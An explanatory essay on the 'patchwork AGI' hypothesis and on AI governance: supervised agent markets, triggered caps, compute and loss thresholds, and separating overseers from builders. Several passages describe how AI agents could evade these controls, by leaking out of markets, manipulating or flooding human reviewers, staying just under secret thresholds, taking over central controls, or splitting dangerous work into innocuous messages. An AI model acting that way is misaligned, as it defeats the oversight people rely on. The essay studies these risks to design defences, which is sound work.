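Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do any task that people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI may first appear as a network of weaker agents with complementary skills. The paper calls this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. Most discussions of AI safety assume instead that AGI will arrive as a single system.

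Their example is a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue, and a third runs code to find trends. A fourth assigns these jobs and writes up the results. The agents may differ in their training, tools or surrounding software, so a patchwork can do things that identical copies can't. A specialist with different data or tools might repair some of the software faults in GPT-5.4 nano's blind spots.

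Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to lead to this. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Standard protocols already let agents find and call each other. The change from a network of tools to an AGI could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. If it were sudden, each agent's individual test scores would be the same before and after the change. The network might not even have an orchestrator, since agents could buy missing skills from each other.

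The agents could also buy skills from people. This complicates the definition of a patchwork AGI, because a group that can ask a human expert for anything is trivially as capable as that expert. Tomašev and colleagues still count the whole as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert or physical jobs. A group that pays a technician to replace a broken chip would qualify, but Christiano's amplification would not, because a person sets the question and organises the copies.

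This distinction matters less for a safety limit. Having a person in charge of the group that builds a successor doesn't make the successor safer, so a cap should count human help in both cases.

A patchwork AGI may emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so overseers would have to watch for trends as well as thresholds. The main sign that Tomašev and colleagues propose is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, over a wide enough range to count as general intelligence. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange the most messages and look for stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

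Groups such as MAKER already solve some tasks that their members can't, so the important part of the test is the range of tasks. An overseer who compared a group with a single agent but allowed the agent only one attempt would raise false alarms.

### Caps that the group's behaviour triggers

To control such networks, Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade with one another inside supervised markets. They propose restrictions of three kinds:

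- *Separated sub-markets.* Agents that run code, for instance, could not directly call agents that hold data. Their requests would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway.
- *Triggered caps.* Automatic monitoring would look for a group that takes an unusual share of the computation, for agents that create new agents at a rising rate, or for a sudden jump in test scores. The operators could then quarantine the agents involved and impose strict quotas on their resources.
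- *Emergency measures.* The operators could switch off risky tools, such as those for self-modification, or slow down all exchanges between agents.

Unlike a per-instance limit, a triggered cap can apply when no single agent has done anything unusual. Suppose 300 agents are each allowed to create one helper an hour. If they all start doing so at the same time, none has broken its own limit, but the network is gaining 300 agents an hour and the cap takes effect.

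Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers can log, slow or block the exchanges between agents, whereas with a single mind they have to align a process they can't see. Vaid's study offers some experimental support, since an early warning in a shared record prevented most of the cheating. It would be harder to insert a warning between two steps inside one model.

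However, overseers can see messages without understanding them, and those who checked agents one at a time would have missed how the simulated agents divided up their markets. The most important group may also be outside any market, made up of instances working inside an AI company. The company owns all of those instances and keeps their logs, so whether outsiders can see the group depends on the company.

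The paper itself raises doubts, the first of which it calls the leakage problem. Agents are worth paying for only if their work affects the real world, but they could also escape through any channel that carries those effects. A fully sealed market would be the safest but would have little economic use.

Human review of what leaves the market may not be enough either. A capable group might manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they can read. If 1,000 agents each submit one action every ten minutes, and each action takes a minute to review, 100 reviewers have to be on duty at all times. Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to stay just below any known threshold, and would therefore keep some triggers secret and change them often. Whoever runs the market's central controls could misuse them, and so could a patchwork AGI that took them over.

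### Rules that count by model

Existing laws mostly apply to models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was convenient while larger training runs were the main source of new capabilities. Regulators could track the scarce chips and energy to see who was building a larger model, and could roughly predict how capable it would be.

The European Union's AI Act follows this pattern. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the changes of 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the systemic-risk category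 depends on a model's capabilities and reach, and its autonomy and access to tools can add to the risk.

Regulators can therefore take some account of how people will use a model. But the threshold does not cover groups of instances. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations stays below it no matter how many copies run or for how long.

Such thresholds also cover fewer strong models than legislators may have expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the detail that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include the later stages of training. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

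A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore miss some models that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (IT之家). McCandlish also thought regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just single training runs. backslashN was more pessimistic about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

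Another proposal measures the model itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends comparing models by *pretraining loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree on common limits and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing this number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that Anthropic uses internally:

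| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Like later training, organising instances into a group adds capability without changing the loss.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests after training, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a record of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The last comes closest to measuring aggregate capability, since research speed reflects everything the company has, including its people.

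### Separating overseers from builders

An amplified overseer is a large group of instances, so a rule that stops 10,000 instances from working together on a successor also stops 10,000 instances from working together to check whether somebody else's AI is safe. A per-instance limit doesn't have this drawback, because it still allows the many weak calls that amplification depends on. A group cap could exempt oversight, but regulators would need a way to tell the two kinds of group apart, perhaps by task, orchestrator or access.

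Separation by task is the best developed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on a company's computation, or on its use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative proposals for slowing AI down. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for a limit that would restrict the computation a company uses to improve AI capabilities but let it use the rest for safety. The definition is meant to hold up even when companies relabel their work, so it would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave capabilities work uncounted. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but the cap would then also restrict the computation available to its overseers.

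Relabelling even a little capabilities work as safety work can matter. Suppose a rule lets a company spend 30% of its computation on capabilities, and the company spends the other 70% on safety. If a tenth of the safety work is really capabilities work, the true share rises from 30% to 37%, almost a quarter more than the rule allows. Small pieces of work are also hard to classify. "Find out why this training run went wrong" can be part of a safety review or part of building a successor, and the instance doing it may lack the information to tell which. An inspector would have to trace which project used the results.

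Iterated amplification makes the boundary between safety work and capabilities work even harder to draw. A group that only reviews another AI's plans is doing safety work. But if developers distil that group into a stronger model to serve as the next overseer, they are also improving AI capabilities. An exemption that included this step would let a company train a stronger model as long as it called the model an overseer.

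Anthropic is trying a version of separation by task. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research on making the next generation more capable. During that time, the company may use the model for security and safety research if it judges the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait about 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension.

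This gives overseers a head start, because groups of the new model can look for dangers before other groups may use it to build anything. But it only postpones the building. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. Outside auditors could decide instead, but they would face the same difficult cases.

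Regulators could also license orchestrators, so that only approved people or programs may run large groups. The orchestrator usually has information about what the whole project is for, even when the workers don't, and there are far fewer orchestrators than instances. Owners of data centres could refuse to run a large group without a licence, which would hinder an AI system that had escaped control. But a licence identifies who is organising the work, not what the work is. The same program can split up a safety review or the design of a new training method. The companies most in need of amplified oversight would have the best claim to licences, and they are also the most able to build a successor. Licensing would also not cover a patchwork without an orchestrator.

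Separating groups by what they can access looks more promising. A group that builds a successor needs the chips to train it, while a group that reviews plans can do much of its work by reading. Regulators could allow very large groups to read code, plans and logs, as long as they could not start a training run or change a model. The owner of the chips could enforce this by refusing training jobs from reviewers, without judging what each job was for.

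A group without chips can still write down how to build a successor, and people can carry the instructions to a group that has chips. A strict rule could limit this by letting reviewers answer only yes or no. Reviewers who give 1,000 answers a day can pass on at most 1,000 bits a day, while 100 pages of instructions (200,000 characters) take about 1.6 million bits in ordinary text. Sending them would take more than four years, or about a year if the reviewers could compress them to a quarter of their size. But reviewers who can't explain a rejection are much less useful, because the people in charge need to know what to fix.

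Overseers also sometimes need more than read access. Some dangers appear only when overseers run a model under unusual conditions or examine its internal workings, so they would need a copy of the model and computation to run it. In Christiano's plan, the overseers also help to train the next agent, which a ban on training would prevent. Separation by access therefore works best for groups that judge AI systems and works badly for the repeated cycle of amplification and distillation.

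### Keeping per-instance limits as one layer

None of these rules would be reliable alone. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, which work well together if they mostly fail for different reasons. Limits on each instance can be one of those layers, because they make a dangerous project require more resources, divide it into more steps and leave more for overseers to see.

Limiting each instance makes a group cap more effective because it raises the cost of the work. In the earlier example, designing a successor takes $1 million of computation with an unrestricted AI and $1 billion with a group of limited instances. If a rule only caps each company's computation for such work at $100 million, a company with an unrestricted AI can design the successor for a hundredth of its allowance. If the rule only limits each instance, anyone with $1 billion to spend can still do it.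 With both limits in force, a company that obeys the rules can't complete the design. But the combined limits have to become stricter over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, and at that rate the $1 billion project would cost less than $100 million within two years.

More steps mean more handovers and more calls to catch mistakes. The group must also store its plans and partial results outside the instances, where an auditor can look for them.

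How much the extra visibility helps depends on whether the overseers judge messages one at a time or examine the whole project. Suppose they have a one in 1,000 chance of recognising each message as part of a dangerous project, independently of the others. A strong instance that sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of being caught, while a group of weak ones that sends 10,000 is almost certain to be caught. But splitting the work also makes each message look more innocent. If the chance for each message falls to one in a million, the group also has only about a 1% chance of being caught, and the overseers gain nothing from the extra 9,990 messages. To benefit from them, the overseers would have to examine the project as a whole, including its computing bill, the files its instances share and the people who run its experiments.
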